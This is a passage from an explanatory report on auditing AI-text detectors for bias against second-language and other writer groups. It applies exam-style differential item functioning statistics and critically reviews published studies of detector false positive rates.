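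It is hard to say which of these comparisons should determine the cut-off. ETS had reason to tolerate some differential functioning, because a candidate disadvantaged by one item loses one mark out of many, and other items may favour them. A detector is more like an exam with a single question, since one flag can start a misconduct case. An institution could instead decide how many extra wrong accusations per 1,000 honest L2 writers it would accept, and compare that number with the standardised gap and its margin of error.

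Rare flags also require large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 delta, an auditor needs about 350 candidates per group for a question that half of them answer correctly. For a detector with a 1% false positive rate, the auditor needs about 7,300 human-written essays per group, even without dividing them into bands. ETS has had to consider similar limits for exams, and *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) examines its minimum sample sizes and the strictness of its rules.

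*An Adjustment for Sample Size in DIF Analysis* proposes recalculating significance as if the sample size were always 100, so that trivial differences would no longer count as significant just because the sample is large. For a question that half the candidates get right, a difference of about 1.3 delta would then be significant. This would work badly for detectors. At a 1% false positive rate, only one essay in a sample of 100 would be expected to be flagged, and by the same arithmetic the rate for L2 writers would have to reach nearly 8% before the gap counted as significant.

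### When the gap changes direction

The Mantel-Haenszel test works best when the odds ratio is similar in every band, a pattern called uniform DIF. Detector B's three odds ratios are 1.59, 1.53 and 2.02. The third is higher but rests on only eight flags, so the pattern is close to uniform. In nonuniform DIF, the odds ratio changes with the matching variable and may even favour different groups at different levels.

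Like the first two, a third invented detector, Detector X, flags 10% of weak native essays, 4% of middling ones and 1% of strong ones. Its rates for L2 essays are 6%, 4% and 5%. Strong L2 writers have about five times the odds of a wrong flag that equally strong native speakers have, while weak L2 writers have lower odds than weak native speakers. The differences in the weak and strong bands cancel out, so the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is exactly 1.

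Logistic regression can find such a pattern. If π is the probability that an essay is flagged, W is the matching variable and G is 1 for L2 writers and 0 for native speakers, the model is

log( π/(1 − π) ) = β₀ + β₁W + β₂G + β₃WG.

The term β₁ allows the flag rate to vary with quality. If β₃ is zero, the odds ratio between the groups is exp(β₂) at every level of quality. DIF is therefore uniform when β₃ is zero and β₂ is not, and nonuniform whenever β₃ is nonzero. To test for either kind, the auditor fits the model with and without the last two terms and checks whether they improve the fit by more than chance would. Stowe and colleagues applied regression models to detectors' results on school essays.

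Suk and Han (2024) compared the methods in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning*, using simulated decisions about four groups of 500 people. When the advantage shifted evenly from some groups to others across the range of the matching variable, logistic regression detected a difference in every simulation, while a Mantel-Haenszel test for several groups detected one in only 4.5%, about the rate expected by chance.

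Regression may indicate DIF where there is none if the true relationship between quality and flags doesn't follow the assumed curve. The Mantel-Haenszel test doesn't assume a curve. An auditor can run both and also plot the flag rates by group and quality, which would have shown the problem with Detector X immediately.

In *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias*, Tay, Woo and colleagues (2022) apply the same reasoning to software that infers personality and other psychological traits. They call such software biased if people with the same true level of a trait receive different predictions depending on their group, or if it is less accurate for one group. They too warn that opposite errors can cancel out, so a model can be biased even when groups have equal average scores.

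### Differential algorithmic functioning

Suk and Han adapt DIF to algorithms that make decisions about people. They replace the exam answer with the algorithm's decision D and ability with a "fair attribute" W, a variable or set of variables that can justifiably influence the decision. An algorithm shows differential algorithmic functioning, or DAF, if

Pr(D = 1 | W, G = focal) ≠ Pr(D = 1 | W, G = reference).

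The Mantel-Haenszel and logistic tests then work as before. Suk and Han add a third test for cases where the logistic curve may not fit. It combines machine-learning models to predict the decision from W alone and checks whether the prediction errors differ between the groups.

They demonstrated the method on records of 11,532 American kindergarten children. They trained an algorithm on 60 facts about each child to predict who would have to repeat the year, and used test scores in reading, maths and general knowledge as the fair attribute. Rates of predicted repetition differed by gender, race, ethnicity and poverty at every threshold from 0.25 to 0.50. Among children with similar test scores, all three methods still found significant differences by gender, race and ethnicity at thresholds up to 0.40, but not above.

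Suk and Han conclude that a threshold above 0.40 can make the algorithm free of DAF. The groups' curves looked similar at 0.45, apart from some divergence by race and poverty at the lowest test scores. But a higher threshold also selects fewer children, so the lack of significance may be partly due to lower statistical power. Similarly, if a developer raises an AI-text detector's threshold and then finds no significant gap between groups, the gap may have closed, or there may be too few flags left to detect it.

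The choice of W determines what these tests measure. Suk and Han point out that the tests check for equal error rates if the auditor matches on the true outcome instead. For a detector, the true outcome is whether a person or a machine wrote the text, so matching on it tests for what Chouldechova calls error rate balance.

When people wrote all the texts, every text has the same label, so matching on the true outcome leaves the auditor with a single table and the raw gap between groups. Detector A clearly fails this test, with a χ² of 20.2, but passes when the auditor matches on quality. DIF methods therefore reveal more than a comparison of false positive rates only if the auditor also matches on something other than the true outcome.

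If the sample includes AI-written texts, it is better to test them separately. A detector could wrongly flag more human essays by L2 writers and also miss more of their AI-written essays. In a combined Mantel-Haenszel test, these differences could cancel out like those of Detector X.

### What should an auditor match on?

Whether to match on a variable depends on how it comes to differ between the groups. Researchers may have set the groups different tasks when collecting the essays. In the 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, the groups differed in age and assignment as well as first language. Genre matters too, since the Czech thesis abstracts were unusually predictable. Matching on prompt, genre and time allowed removes differences unrelated to how second-language writers write.

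This works only if both groups appear in each category. If the L2 writers all answered one prompt and the native speakers another, an auditor who matches on prompt has nothing to compare, and no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the writer's background.

Whether to match on length is less clear. If one collection consists of 150-word extracts and the other of full essays, the collector created the difference, and matching on length makes sense. But L2 writers may also write less than native speakers in the same hour. If the detector makes more mistakes on short texts, their shorter essays are part of why it disadvantages them, and matching on length would remove that part from the measured gap.

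The case for matching on essay quality is that it resembles what exam designers do. It can show whether the detector penalises weak writing in general, as Detector A does. This matters because a tenth of the native speakers in the weak band are wrongly flagged, and a remedy aimed only at L2 writers would not help them.

Under Suk and Han's definition, writing quality is hard to defend as a fair attribute for a detector. In their example, test scores can be a fair attribute because low achievement can be a legitimate reason for a child to repeat a school year. Poor writing, however, does not justify an accusation of AI use. An auditor can still match on quality to investigate the cause of a gap between groups, but a matched gap of zero would not make the detector fair.

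Quality is also hard to measure fairly. If markers deduct points for foreign-sounding phrases, an L2 essay needs a better argument than a native speaker's to reach the same band. The two essays then have equal marks but differ in ways the detector may respond to. Tay and colleagues make a similar point about what they call fallible ground truth, arguing that a measure used to check a model needs the same scrutiny as any other data.

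Wide bands can also create a gap between matched groups. Suppose a detector flags 15% of very weak essays and 5% of slightly better ones, regardless of who wrote them, and the auditor puts both kinds in one band. If 80% of the L2 essays in the band are very weak, compared with 50% of the native ones, the detector flags 13% of the L2 essays and 10% of the native ones. Splitting the band to separate the two kinds of essay would remove this apparent DIF.

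Perplexity is the worst variable to match on when testing a detector for fairness. A detector that flags every text with a perplexity below 10 will flag all texts with a perplexity of 8 and none with a perplexity of 12, whoever wrote them. The gap between groups matched on perplexity is therefore always zero, even if the detector flags 60% of honest L2 writers and 5% of honest native speakers. It flags L2 writers because their vocabulary is predictable, and matching on perplexity hides that.

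The comparison is still useful for finding a cause. If a gap remains after matching on perplexity, the detector must be responding to something else that differs between the groups. This seems true of Plagramme, the commercial detector whose scores barely followed perplexity. If the gap disappears, predictable wording is a likely cause, but other features of a text may change along with its perplexity. Experiments that reword the same author's text can test that explanation more directly.

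### Why both gaps belong in an audit

The raw gap measures harm to the group. Detector A wrongly flags 7.3% of honest L2 writers and 2.8% of honest native speakers. Native speakers who write equally weak essays face the same risk, but that doesn't help L2 writers, who are more often in that position. Auditors should not subtract the 4.5 points that come from essay quality and report only the remainder as bias.

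The matched gap helps show what needs fixing. Both detectors flag too many weak essays, so their developers could add honest but clumsy writing to the training data. That might be enough for Detector A, but Detector B's developer also has to find out what distinguishes L2 essays from native essays of similar quality. The difference may be something other than the writers' language background, such as a topic the auditor did not match on. Suk and Han say more generally that DIF is necessary for bias but not sufficient to prove it.

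The raw gap also depends on who is writing, so the same detector can have different gaps at different universities. At a selective university where L2 writers' essays had the same mix of quality as native speakers' essays, Detector A would have no raw gap. Detector B would flag 4.5% of L2 essays and 2.8% of native essays, a gap of 1.7 points instead of 8.2. If an audit reports the flag rates for each band as well as the totals, a university can estimate the gap for its own students by weighting those rates by the share of each group's essays in each band.

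### A bias that all the detectors share

Exam designers seldom have an independent measure of ability, so they usually match candidates on their total score in the exam itself. An auditor could do the same by treating several detectors as the exam questions and matching essays on how many detectors flagged them, but this would be a mistake if the detectors share a bias.

In the extreme case, seven detectors always agree. Every essay then has a total of zero or seven flags, and essays with the same total have identical results on every detector. No detector shows DIF, no matter how many more L2 writers than native speakers they flag. The 2023 study partly resembles this case, because all seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays.

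The method can even single out the wrong detector. Suppose six detectors quadruple the odds that an L2 essay is flagged, and a seventh treats the groups equally. Suppose also that the detectors' errors are independent after accounting for each detector's strictness and how suspicious each essay looks in general. An L2 essay then doesn't have to look as suspicious as a native one to collect, say, three flags. Among essays with the same total, the odds that the fair detector flagged an L2 essay are exactly a quarter of the odds that it flagged a native one. The fair detector therefore appears biased in favour of L2 writers, while each biased detector differs only slightly from the rest.

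Anderson and colleagues, like many exam analysts, used a procedure called purification, which removes items that show DIF from the total score and then repeats the analysis. This makes sense when only a few of an exam's items are biased. In the example with seven detectors, it would remove the fair detector and base the total only on the biased ones.

When DIF analysis matches texts on their total score across detectors, it can show only that one detector behaves differently from the others. To find a bias that all the detectors share, the auditor needs outside evidence of who wrote each text. Essays written before ChatGPT provide that evidence, so auditors of detectors are in a better position than most exam designers.

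Auditors of behavioural monitors often have to match people on a verdict that may be biased in the same way as the monitor. If a misconduct panel wrongly finds someone guilty, the monitor's flag will look correct. Tay and colleagues cite a case from health care in which an algorithm gave sicker Black patients the same risk scores as healthier white patients. It was trained to predict the cost of care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Matching patients on their health revealed the problem, much of which would have stayed hidden if they had been matched on cost.

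### People who belong to several groups

A detector can have the same average error rate for L2 writers as for native speakers, and the same for men as for women, but still be unfair to L2 men. Suppose the four groups are the same size, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of native-speaking men, 3% of native-speaking women, 3% of L2 men and 1% of L2 women. The average is 2% for each sex and each language group, so an auditor who compares only one characteristic at a time will find no gap.

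Suk and Han (2024) call this interactive DAF, meaning that the difference associated with one characteristic depends on another, after matching. They detect it by adding further interaction terms to the logistic regression. Whether an interaction exists can depend on how the auditor measures differences. Suppose the rates were 1% for non-L2 men, 3% for L2 men, 3% for non-L2 women and 9% for L2 women. Being an L2 writer would triple the risk for both sexes, so there would be no interaction in relative risk. But it would add two percentage points to men's risk and six to women's, so the extra harm to L2 women would be clear in the number of wrongful accusations.

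Smaller groups also provide weaker evidence. In Suk and Han's simulations, the test for interactions detected a real interaction 80% of the time with 500 people in each of four groups, and 98% of the time with 1,000. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of essays would be expected to produce only five flags in a group of 500.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly. An and Kim's example, with two income levels and three racial categories, has 19 possible comparisons between pairs of groups. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 62%. The same formula gives an honest student's chance of being wrongly flagged at least once over many essays.

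An auditor who made these comparisons for 13 detectors would run 247 tests and expect about 12 false alarms. Exam analysts have the same problem. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when an analysis flags only about 5% of items for DIF, many of those results could be due to chance.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% standard by the number of tests, so with 19 tests a result would need a p-value below 0.26%. An and Kim argue that this is too strict when the same people appear in several comparisons, because the tests tend to produce false alarms together. Their simulations of 1,000 candidates taking a 20-question exam confirmed this, and the correction was more excessive when the groups overlapped more. An unnecessarily strict standard makes real differences harder to find, which is especially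 harmful when flags are rare.

An and Kim propose parametric bootstrapping. To apply it to a detector, an auditor would start with a model that predicts flags without using group membership. The auditor would use this model to generate many artificial sets of flags for the same essays, run all the comparisons on each set, and record the smallest p-value from each. A real result would count as significant only if fewer than 5% of the artificial sets produced a smaller p-value. The artificial data keep the actual overlap between groups, so the method accounts for it automatically. In An and Kim's simulations, it kept the overall false alarm rate close to 5%.

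Overlap also makes it hard to identify which characteristic matters. Suppose a detector reacts only to L2 writing, and most of the L2 writers at a university are Asian. A comparison of Asian and white students will probably also show a gap. An and Kim call this signal interference. In their simulations, a question that disadvantaged only low-income candidates also appeared to disadvantage a racial group when race and income were closely linked. To check for a separate effect of race, they included the income effect in the artificial data and looked for a racial difference larger than the income effect alone would produce.

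If Asian students receive more wrong flags, the raw gap is real and the risk to them is the same even if the detector responds only to second-language writing. The cause matters to a developer who needs to know what to change. An and Kim caution that their method requires the analyst to choose which effect to treat as real, and suggest choosing before seeing the results. If both effects are real, the model may attribute part of the other effect to the chosen one, and the test will then understate the other effect.

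## Studies that compare groups of writers

The most direct way to look for unequal errors is to run a detector on human-written texts from two groups and compare the share it flags in each. Researchers have done this with exam essays, journal abstracts, school assignments and text messages. Their results range from no gap to one of 56 percentage points against second-language (L2) writers. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the texts, detectors and thresholds they used.

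### The TOEFL essays

In April 2023, Liang and colleagues released a study of seven widely used detectors. They tested them on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders (usually aged 13 or 14) from a public dataset for research on automated marking. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

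To test whether limited vocabulary was responsible, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average share flagged fell to 11.8%. When they asked it to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the share flagged rose to 56.7%. AI rewriting thus made the detectors much less likely to attribute the TOEFL essays to AI, which suggests that they were responding to wording more than to origin. These two figures aren't ordinary false positive rates, because the rewritten essays were no longer purely human work.

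The sample was small, but chance can't explain the result. With 91 essays, a rate of 61% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and the gap was 56 points. The bigger problem is that the two sets of essays differed in almost everything:

- Age: most people take the TOEFL to apply to a university, so the writers were probably several years older than the eighth-graders.
- Topic: the two groups answered different questions, under different instructions.
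- Source: people may post essays on a forum because they are good, or because they follow a template that other candidates can copy.
- Length: detectors are less reliable on short texts. Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism and AI detection, reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts below its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*.

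Matching can't remove these differences, because no native speaker in the sample sat the TOEFL and no L2 writer came from the American dataset. The L2 writers were also all Chinese, so the result may not hold for speakers of other languages.

A second analysis in the same study avoids some of these problems by holding genre, field and date roughly constant. Liang and colleagues measured the perplexity of the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted to a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts from countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even when reviewers had given the papers similar ratings. But the p-value was 0.035, which in a sample this size implies a small difference, about a tenth of a standard deviation if the two groups were equally large. The researchers also did not report how many of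 these abstracts a detector would flag.

"GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers" (Liang et al., 2023) cautions that most of the detectors it tested relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and that newer detectors might behave differently. Detection companies have since re-tested their own products on the paper's TOEFL essays.

### Detectors trained on the people they judge

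In 2024, Jiang and three colleagues at ETS reported a very different result in *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment*. They built their own detectors instead of testing existing products, using 10,000 essays by people who had taken the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school, and 10,000 essays that ChatGPT wrote in answer to the same 50 questions. The detectors used GPT-2 perplexity and features from ETS's automated marking software, such as grammatical errors. Zu, Fauss and Li (2025) report in *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* that the best detector was nearly 100% accurate on essays held back from training, with no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

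A detector can use perplexity without disadvantaging L2 writers, depending on the human examples it is trained on. Suppose that 80% of AI essays use plain wording, compared with 5% of native speakers' essays and 60% of L2 writers'. If all the human examples come from native speakers, plain wording is 16 times as common in AI text as in human text, and the classifier will treat it as strong evidence of AI authorship. If half come from L2 writers, 32.5% of the human examples use plain wording. It is then only about 2.5 times as common in AI text, so the classifier has to find other differences.

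Zu and colleagues' own experiment shows that detectors can have low false positive rates even on short essays written in a second language. They used 5,745 essays from a standardised test of English proficiency, whose candidates are presumably mostly L2 writers. Each candidate had ten minutes to write at least 100 words. The researchers trained several detectors on some of these essays and on AI essays answering the same 20 questions, then tested them on another 1,000 human essays. Detectors that adapted RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, wrongly flagged between 1 and 9 of the 1,000. Simpler classifiers, which used perplexity and ten linguistic features, wrongly flagged between 14 and 41.

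The conditions were favourable, however, because the training and test essays answered the same questions and candidates wrote all the human essays in test centres. The researchers also inserted artificial typing errors into the AI essays, changing about 3.5% of the words, so a classifier could have learned to recognise those errors instead of AI writing. They did not compare error rates between groups.

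A detector trained this way also needs frequent updating. The RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-4 essays missed 192 of 1,000 essays by the older GPT-3.5. Hao (2026) found in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that detectors trained on earlier OpenAI models generally performed poorly on essays by o4-mini and GPT-5, although one trained on essays by all the models did well.

Hao, who also worked on the GRE study, considers calls to ban detectors an overreaction to the TOEFL results. He notes that societies respond to car accidents by regulating cars, not banning them. The GRE study shows that bias against L2 writers is avoidable, at least when a detector's developers have thousands of authentic essays on the same questions. A university that buys a general-purpose detector rarely has such a collection for each assignment, and Hao warns that detectors become less reliable when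 conditions differ from those in training. The two studies are compatible, because the TOEFL study tested general detectors on writers they may not have been trained on, while the GRE study tested a detector built for the test's own candidates. The GRE detector was also nearly 100% accurate, so it made too few errors for error rates to differ much between groups, and its lack of bias is weak evidence about less accurate products.

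### Journal abstracts and a learner corpus

Comparing texts of the same kind removes some of the differences that complicated the TOEFL study. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested three detectors on 72 abstracts published by 2021 in nine journals. He classed half as native and half as non-native by the country of the authors' institutions, with equal numbers from both groups in each of three broad fields.

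GPTZero flagged none of the abstracts. ZeroGPT flagged 7 of the 36 abstracts by native speakers and 5 of the 36 by non-native speakers. DetectGPT, an online tool with the same name as the method described earlier, flagged 10 and 13. In each group, 16 of the 36 abstracts were flagged by at least one tool. The differences between fields were larger. DetectGPT wrongly flagged 42% of the abstracts in technology and engineering but 12.5% of those in the social sciences.

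GPTZero flagged none of the 36 non-native abstracts, but this is weak evidence that the groups face equal risks. With a true false positive rate of 8%, it would still have a 5% chance of flagging none. Classifying authors by institution also puts a Chinese researcher at an American university in the native group. And published abstracts have been through peer review and often professional editing, which may remove features that distinguish second-language writing.

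Pratama found a gap between the native and non-native groups after asking two chatbots to improve the readability of every abstract. GPTZero labelled 18 of the 72 edited non-native abstracts as entirely AI-generated, but only 8 of the 72 edited native ones. A chatbot had edited these abstracts, so the labels are not false positives in the usual sense, but they could still lead an editor to treat an author's own research summary as machine-made. The difference in average scores had a p-value of 0.036, which would not be significant after correcting for the three tools tested. The test also treated two edited versions of the same abstract as independent. At least one of the GPTZero figures is wrong, because the paper gives false negative rates of 2.78% for the native group and 8.33% for the non-native group, but 2.78% for the two equal-sized groups combined.

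*Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) used a much better sample for this purpose, the ICNALE collection of essays by learners of English in Asia and a smaller number of native speakers. All 2,569 writers answered the same two questions, about banning smoking in restaurants and about part-time jobs, so topic could not explain a difference between groups. For each of the 5,138 human essays, 12 language models wrote a counterpart in the persona of someone with the same sex, field of study, proficiency and language environment. Li and Wan then tested ten detectors, with thresholds meant to give a false positive rate of 5%.

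English proficiency significantly affected the accuracy of all ten detectors, and language environment affected nine, but sex had no significant effect on any of them. Accuracy here combines human and AI texts, and 12 of every 13 texts are AI-written. If a detector's false positive rate for one group rose from 5% to 20%, its accuracy for that group would fall by only 1.2 percentage points. A significant difference in accuracy could therefore come almost entirely from AI essays that the detector missed.

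Binoculars, for example, had an adjusted accuracy of 89.8% for native speakers and between 94.4% and 95.1% for learners, probably because it missed more of the AI essays that imitated native speakers. For a bias against native speakers to explain the gap through false positives alone, the detector would have to flag their essays at a rate at least 60 percentage points higher than learners' essays. There were also only 73 native speakers, and they formed a separate category in both the proficiency and the language-environment variables, so the analysis could not separate the two effects for them. A table of false positive rates for the human essays would have been far more informative.

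### Forty thousand school essays

Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of demographic groups, *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*. They combined three public datasets to obtain 41,743 persuasive essays by American pupils aged roughly 11 to 18, including 10,664 by English-language learners (ELLs). They tested 16 detection systems, some of them variants of the same method, for differences by sex, race, ELL status and economic disadvantage.

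For each system, Stowe and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted its errors from the writer's economic status, English language learner (ELL) status, race and sex, along with the essay's perplexity and length in words. They then used dominance analysis to estimate how much each factor contributed to the regression's predictions. They counted an effect as meaningful if it was statistically significant and accounted for at least 5% of the total contribution. Of the 64 combinations of system and writer attribute, 12 met both conditions. Five of these concerned economic status, four ELL status, two race and one sex.

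Essays by better-off pupils were more likely to be flagged in three of the five economic effects and less likely in the other two. In all four ELL effects, the learners' essays were more likely to be flagged. The table compares these four systems with three of the most accurate ones. AUROC is the accuracy index used in the polygraph calculations, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The false positive rates are calculated from the precision and recall that Stowe and colleagues report for a separate benchmark with equal numbers of human and AI essays.

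| System | AUROC | False positive rate in benchmark | Average ELL score minus non-ELL score | Contribution of ELL status | Counted as meaningful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive (MAGE) | 0.477 | 14% | 0.180 | 79.1% | Yes |
| Ghostbuster | 0.667 | 34% | 0.143 | 6.5% | Yes |
| Zippy | 0.262 | 58% | 0.135 | 14.8% | Yes |
| BiScope (Essay) | 0.805 | 14% | 0.016 | 5.3% | Yes |
| Glimpse | 0.948 | 10% | 0.047 | 0.9% | No |
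| Binoculars | 0.907 | 12% | 0.010 | 0.5% | No |
| Desklib | 0.994 | 2% | 0.001 | 0.04% | No |

Two of the four systems with a meaningful ELL effect were worse than guessing, and only BiScope (Essay) was reasonably accurate. All five systems with an AUROC above 0.8 gave ELL essays higher average scores, by at most 0.047. The study therefore suggests a small, fairly consistent disadvantage for ELL writers among the better systems, and much larger disadvantages among systems that are too inaccurate to use.

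The 5% rule doesn't measure the size of the gap. Glimpse's gap was about three times as large as BiScope (Essay)'s, but only BiScope's counted under the rule. Each factor's contribution is measured relative to the others, so a large gap can look unimportant if perplexity or length predicts the errors better. ELL status can also dominate a regression that predicts very little.

Stowe and colleagues also found that the regression tended to explain errors less well for systems with a higher AUROC, with a correlation of −0.49. They suggest that better detectors may be less biased. That is plausible, but with 16 systems the correlation just misses significance at the usual 5% level. The regression's fit also reflects errors explained by perplexity and length, so it doesn't measure group bias alone.

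### Should the regression include perplexity?

Adjusting for perplexity in a regression, like matching on it, can hide a disadvantage that arises because a group's wording is more predictable. Systems such as Binoculars compute their scores from perplexity, so the ELL coefficient mostly measures the difference that remains after the main suspected cause is removed.

In these data, however, the adjustment sometimes increased the apparent disadvantage. RADAR, a trained classifier, gave non-ELL essays slightly higher scores on average, by 0.006, but after adjustment it showed a significant effect against ELL writers, larger than that of most other systems. This could happen if ELL pupils' mistakes made their essays less predictable and so protected them from being flagged. Comparing their essays with non-ELL essays of equal perplexity would leave out that protection, which ELL pupils have in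 a real classroom, so the unadjusted difference is a better guide to the risk.

The regression had no term for the question the pupil answered, the pupil's school year or the quality of the essay. The source of the essays is also a problem, because one of the three datasets, ELLIPSE, contains only ELL writers, and at least 44% of the ELL essays in the combined sample appear only there. If those essays differ from the rest in topic or preparation, the effect of those differences will appear in the regression as an effect of ELL status. This problem was more extreme in the TOEFL study.

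### Thresholds no school would use

Stowe and colleagues set each system's threshold at its equal error rate, where the share of human texts it wrongly flags is about the same as the share of AI texts it misses. This applies the same rule to every system, but it means that a weak system flags many human-written texts. At these settings, Ghostbuster flagged about a third of the human-written essays in the benchmark.

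The gap at such a threshold can be a poor guide to the gap at a strict one. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same average, but the focal group's scores are spread 20% more widely. A threshold that flags 34% of the reference group's human-written essays flags 37% of the focal group's, a ratio of 1.1. A threshold raised to flag only 1% of the reference group's essays flags 2.6% of the focal group's. An auditor who tested only the first setting could dismiss the difference as minor, though at the second setting honest writers in the focal group are 2.6 times as likely to be flagged.

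The reverse can also happen if the groups differ in the middle range of scores but not at the top. Reporting each group's false positive rate at several strict thresholds would show which is the case. The sample has more than 10,000 ELL essays, which is enough to do this at a threshold of 1%.

### Seven systems against one

Stowe and colleagues then divided the pupils into 16 subgroups, one for each combination of the four attributes, and compared each subgroup with all the other pupils. They report that seven systems misclassified essays by non-White ELL pupils more often, while only one misclassified essays by White ELL pupils more often. They conclude that the disadvantage falls disproportionately on non-White learners.

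The sample contains 9,443 essays by non-White ELL pupils but only 1,221 by White ones. Splitting each group by sex and economic status gives subgroups that average about 2,360 and 305 essays. If a system flags a third of all essays, a gap has to reach about 4 percentage points in a subgroup of 2,360 to pass the study's strict significance test, but about 11 points in a subgroup of 305. If a system disadvantaged both groups by 7 points, the study would probably detect it only for the non-White learners.

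The count of seven also includes Binoculars, whose only significant result for a non-White ELL subgroup was a difference of 0.03 in that subgroup's favour. Without it, six systems had an effect against at least one such subgroup. The right test would compare White and non-White ELL pupils directly, or include an interaction between race and ELL status in the regression. There may be a real difference in one system, DeTeCtive (MAGE), where the error gaps were 0.15 to 0.16 for the non-White ELL subgroups, compared with 0.10 for the one White ELL subgroup with a significant result.

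Grouping all non-White pupils together also hides differences among them. When Stowe and colleagues examined six racial and ethnic categories, most systems were more likely to flag essays by Asian and Pacific Islander pupils and less likely to flag those by Black pupils. No system showed a significant difference for Native American pupils, but the sample included only 208 of their essays.

Small samples also weaken the finding that human judges showed no bias. Three experts judged 800 texts between them, half written by pupils and half by an AI model. Their accuracies ranged from 45% to 53%, about the same as guessing. No expert's results differed significantly by any attribute. One expert's results did differ by 0.183 between economic groups, a larger difference than for any of the 16 detection systems, but each expert saw too few texts for even a difference of that size to be significant.

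### Dialect, disability and informal English

In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) studied a wider range of groups. They work for the company behind Grammarly, which sells its own AI detector, but they did not test it. They collected about 208,000 human-written texts, including school essays, blog posts, news articles and short messages, and had language models rewrite each one in a style suited to its writer's group. They then ran four detectors at their default thresholds.

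Basu and colleagues give their main results as precision and recall for "human-written texts". They write that low recall means a risk of labelling human writing as AI-generated, so recall here must be the share of human texts that the detector correctly passes, rather than the usual share of AI texts that it catches. The false positive rate is therefore 1 minus recall.

A calculation confirms that the recall for human texts, R, is the share of human texts left unflagged. If S is the share of AI texts flagged, and there are equal numbers of human and AI texts, the share of flags that are right is S / (S + 1 − R). For Desklib on messages in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), R is 0.20 and S is 0.66, which gives 0.66/1.46, or 45%. An appendix to the paper reports the same figure. If R were the share of human texts flagged, the result would be 77%.

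Converted this way, the results for Desklib, the most accurate of the four on school essays, are as follows:

| Texts | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| School essays, non-ELL | 15% | 99% |
| School essays, ELL | 23% | 99% |
| School essays, no disability | 16% | 99% |
| School essays, disability | 19% | 99% |
| Messages in Standard American English | 65% | 88% |
| Messages in AAVE | 80% | 66% |
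| Messages in Singlish (Singaporean English) | 74% | 67% |
| Sentences in "Gen Z" slang | 88% | 40% |

Desklib wrongly flags most short messages in any dialect, a more striking result than the 15-point gap between AAVE and Standard American English. Among the slang sentences, it flags human texts more than twice as often as AI ones. Hao notes that detectors become much less accurate on short texts, which contain too little evidence, so length may explain much of this. The messages in each dialect also came from different collections, so they may differ in topic and length as well as dialect.

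The slang sentences could have provided a better comparison, because each has a formal English counterpart with the same meaning, but the figures for the formal sentences are inconsistent. Desklib's recall for the human and AI versions implies that 62% of its flags were right, but the paper reports 50%.

Results for disability differ by detector. Desklib wrongly flags essays by pupils with disabilities slightly more often, RADAR flags the two groups about equally (35% and 34%), and ZipPy flags those with disabilities less often (74% against 85%). A fourth detector, E5, appears to have a large gap, flagging 81% of essays by pupils with disabilities and 63% of the others. But its precision on the AI texts would fit these rates only if the two groups were swapped, so the direction of the gap is uncertain. A single label for all disabilities may also hide opposite effects. *The Misclassification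 of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* says the suspicion that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI rests on anecdotal evidence, and school records that list only "disability" can't be used to test it.

A detector can have similar false-positive rates across groups just because it flags very little. ZipPy wrongly flagged only 1% or 2% of the human-written messages in each dialect, but it also flagged almost none of the AI-written ones.

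Both Basu and colleagues and Stowe and colleagues tested Desklib on essays from the same public dataset, but the first study found a gap of 8 percentage points for ELL pupils and the second found a difference of 0.001. Different thresholds may partly explain the discrepancy. Stowe and colleagues adjusted theirs using essays from similar pupils, and Desklib then flagged about 2% of human essays in the benchmark, whereas the default setting flagged at least 15% of the ELL and non-ELL essays in BAID. Differences in how the essays were sampled or prepared could also have contributed.

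### Differences between populations

BAID also shows how much a false positive rate depends on the kind of text. RADAR wrongly flagged about 1% of news articles, about 35% of school essays and between 69% and 78% of blog posts, depending on the blogger's age. These differences are far larger than those between most groups of pupils writing the same kind of essay. When two groups in a study write different kinds of text, even a very large gap in their false positive rates may have little to do with the groups themselves.

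Age could also affect how often detectors flag a writer's work. Among bloggers, Desklib flagged 8% of posts by teenagers and 20% of those by people in their forties. If the detectors in the TOEFL study had the same tendency, part of the gap between TOEFL candidates and eighth-graders came from their difference in age. In school essays, however, Desklib's false positive rate was higher in grade 8 (11%) than in grade 12 (7%).

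Adding more variables to a regression would help with differences like these, but some of these differences are closely tied to group membership. L2 writers may have learned to write essays from a template in a test-preparation course, or may work mostly in fields with rigid conventions. Park and colleagues similarly argue that high scores for non-native academic writing may reflect subject matter, disciplinary conventions or personal habits. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, argues that writers in any group can use a formal register and a rigid template. It suggests that if such writing looks more machine-like, part of the gap between groups may come from the conditions in which each group usually writes.

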